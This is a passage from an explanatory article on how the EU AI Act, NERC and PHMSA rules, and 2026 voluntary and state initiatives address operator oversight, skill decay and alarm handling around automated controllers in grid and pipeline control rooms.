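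The requirement for a safe halt may have more effect, because stopping a grid controller in the middle of a disturbance isn't safe if nothing else is managing the voltage. A provider would probably need a fallback controller or an operator ready to take over. An operator would need enough time for the handover, and the article doesn't specify how much.

It is also unclear which control-room systems the Act covers. Its preamble describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that directly protect the infrastructure or people but aren't necessary for the infrastructure to function. Software that warns of dangerous pressure in a gas pipe fits this description well. A controller that runs the compressors may not, because the pipeline can't work without it, even though its failure could do more harm. The Act's general definition of a safety component is broader and includes parts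 whose failure endangers people or property. Swissgrid's Autopilot is a doubtful case for the additional reason that Switzerland is not in the EU.

### Practice without the AI controller

The rules match the problems of automation unevenly:

| Problem | Closest rule | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Skill decay | Nuclear requalification; restoration drills | Routine tasks that a grid or pipeline controller has taken over |
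| Falling attention and over-reliance | Limits on hours; Article 14 on automation bias | How often operators check a system that usually works |
| Missed or misread alarms | Pipeline alarm plans; NERC's alarm monitor | Whether operators believe a correct alarm |
| Handover | Pipeline communication tests; Article 14's safe halt | Time for the operator to understand the process |

The most obvious gap is that neither Article 14 nor any of these pipeline or grid rules requires operators to run the process regularly with a learned controller switched off. Article 14 gives operators the means to override the system, but they also need to know what to do afterwards.

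NERC could narrow this gap by changing PER-005 so that a task stays on the company's list for as long as operators might have to take it back. The company would then have to verify that operators can still do the task. A simulator would be enough for most tasks. The duty could exclude controllers with a reliable fallback, so that companies don't pay for practice they will hardly ever need.

### Did the rules work?

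Companies did not yet have to follow the pipeline rules when the Marshall spill happened in July 2010, so we can't use the spill to judge whether the rules work. PHMSA (2011) moved several deadlines six months earlier, to August 2012, including those for alarm management and maximum hours.

Two later spills in California involved similar problems with alarms and training. In May 2015 a corroded pipeline burst near Refugio State Beach and released about 123,000 gallons of oil. PHMSA's investigators found that the company had not set its alarms to levels that would alert staff to the leak, and that an operator restarted the line after it burst. They also criticised the training on emergency shutdowns and leak alarms. In October 2021 operators of an offshore pipeline near Huntington Beach received eight leak alarms over about 13 hours and repeatedly restarted the line. The NTSB named insufficient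 training as a contributing factor.

These accidents show that the rules don't reliably stop operators from restarting a leaking line. They aren't enough to judge the rules overall, because a leak that an operator catches within minutes rarely leads to a major investigation. A fairer test would compare how quickly operators recognised leaks before and after 2012.

Enforcement figures are also inconclusive. PHMSA's *Cited Regulation Information*, with data up to August 2026, lists one case since 2010 that cites the requirement for gas companies to set maximum working hours. Nearly all companies may comply, which is easy when each chooses its own maximum. Inspectors may also find few violations because they have little time to compare work schedules with company policy.

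The record on the grid is also mixed. In September 2011 a blackout cut off about 2.7 million customers in the south-western United States and Mexico. FERC and NERC found that operators had known too little about conditions on neighbouring grids, although certification was already mandatory. In February 2021, when power stations failed in extreme cold, Texas operators ordered cuts of up to 20,000 megawatts and prevented a complete collapse. FirstEnergy's operators had not made such a cut in 2003, but they didn't know how serious the situation was, whereas the Texas operators could tell from the falling frequency. Better training is therefore only one possible explanation for the difference.

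### Voluntary frameworks and state inquiries in 2026

Some of the work on AI in control rooms is now voluntary. In March 2026, Idaho National Laboratory published the *Cognito Workbook 2026*, which helps utilities decide which uses of AI to pursue. Utilities can stop after assessing the opportunity and its possible consequences, or go on to plan the project in detail.

EPRI, the electricity industry's research institute, plans to develop shared methods and open-source tools for assessing AI before a utility uses it, according to its *SAFERai.power*. EPRI announced the plan on 6 August, according to the American Public Power Association. More than 25 founding members have joined, including NERC, MISO and Microsoft, according to T&D World's *EPRI Launches AI Risk Assessment Initiative for Electric Utilities*. Members pay between $15,000 and $40,000 a year, depending on their size, and each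 contributes about 80 hours of expert time.

The framework distinguishes advisory systems, supervised action, guarded autonomy and exceptional autonomous use. Safeguards are stronger for systems that have more freedom to act and for those whose mistakes could do more damage. TenneT's GridOptions would clearly be advisory, while Swissgrid's Autopilot would fall into one of the autonomous categories.

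EPRI wants separate evidence from the company that sells a system and the utility that uses it, because a sound product can still be unsafe in a particular control room. The utility's evidence would cover training, procedures, monitoring and human oversight. The plan also includes safe fallback behaviour and conditions that trigger a new assessment, which could address the problem of retrained controllers. EPRI has not listed a test of how operators perform when the AI is off, though one would fit into the utility's evidence. EPRI expects to publish version 1.0 in the second year and the full toolkit in 2028.

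State regulators have started with the more basic question of where utilities use AI. New York's Public Service Commission voted on 17 September to require them to report on it twice a year (WXXI News, *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, 2026). The first reports are due within 60 days, in mid-November. The trade publication Utility Dive reports that each utility must list every use of AI and disclose its policies and procedures, which the commission will compare with commonly accepted frameworks.

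The order defines AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals set by people. This definition could include conventional automatic generation control, so two utilities with the same equipment might submit different lists. The uses mentioned publicly so far include inspections, outage forecasts and customer service, none of which is closed-loop control of the grid.

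Connecticut may open a similar inquiry. Its attorney general and consumer counsel asked the state's utility regulator for one in October, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). In their petition, they ask how much human oversight each system has. To check whether this oversight works, a regulator could also ask when operators last did the same task without the system and how well they did it.
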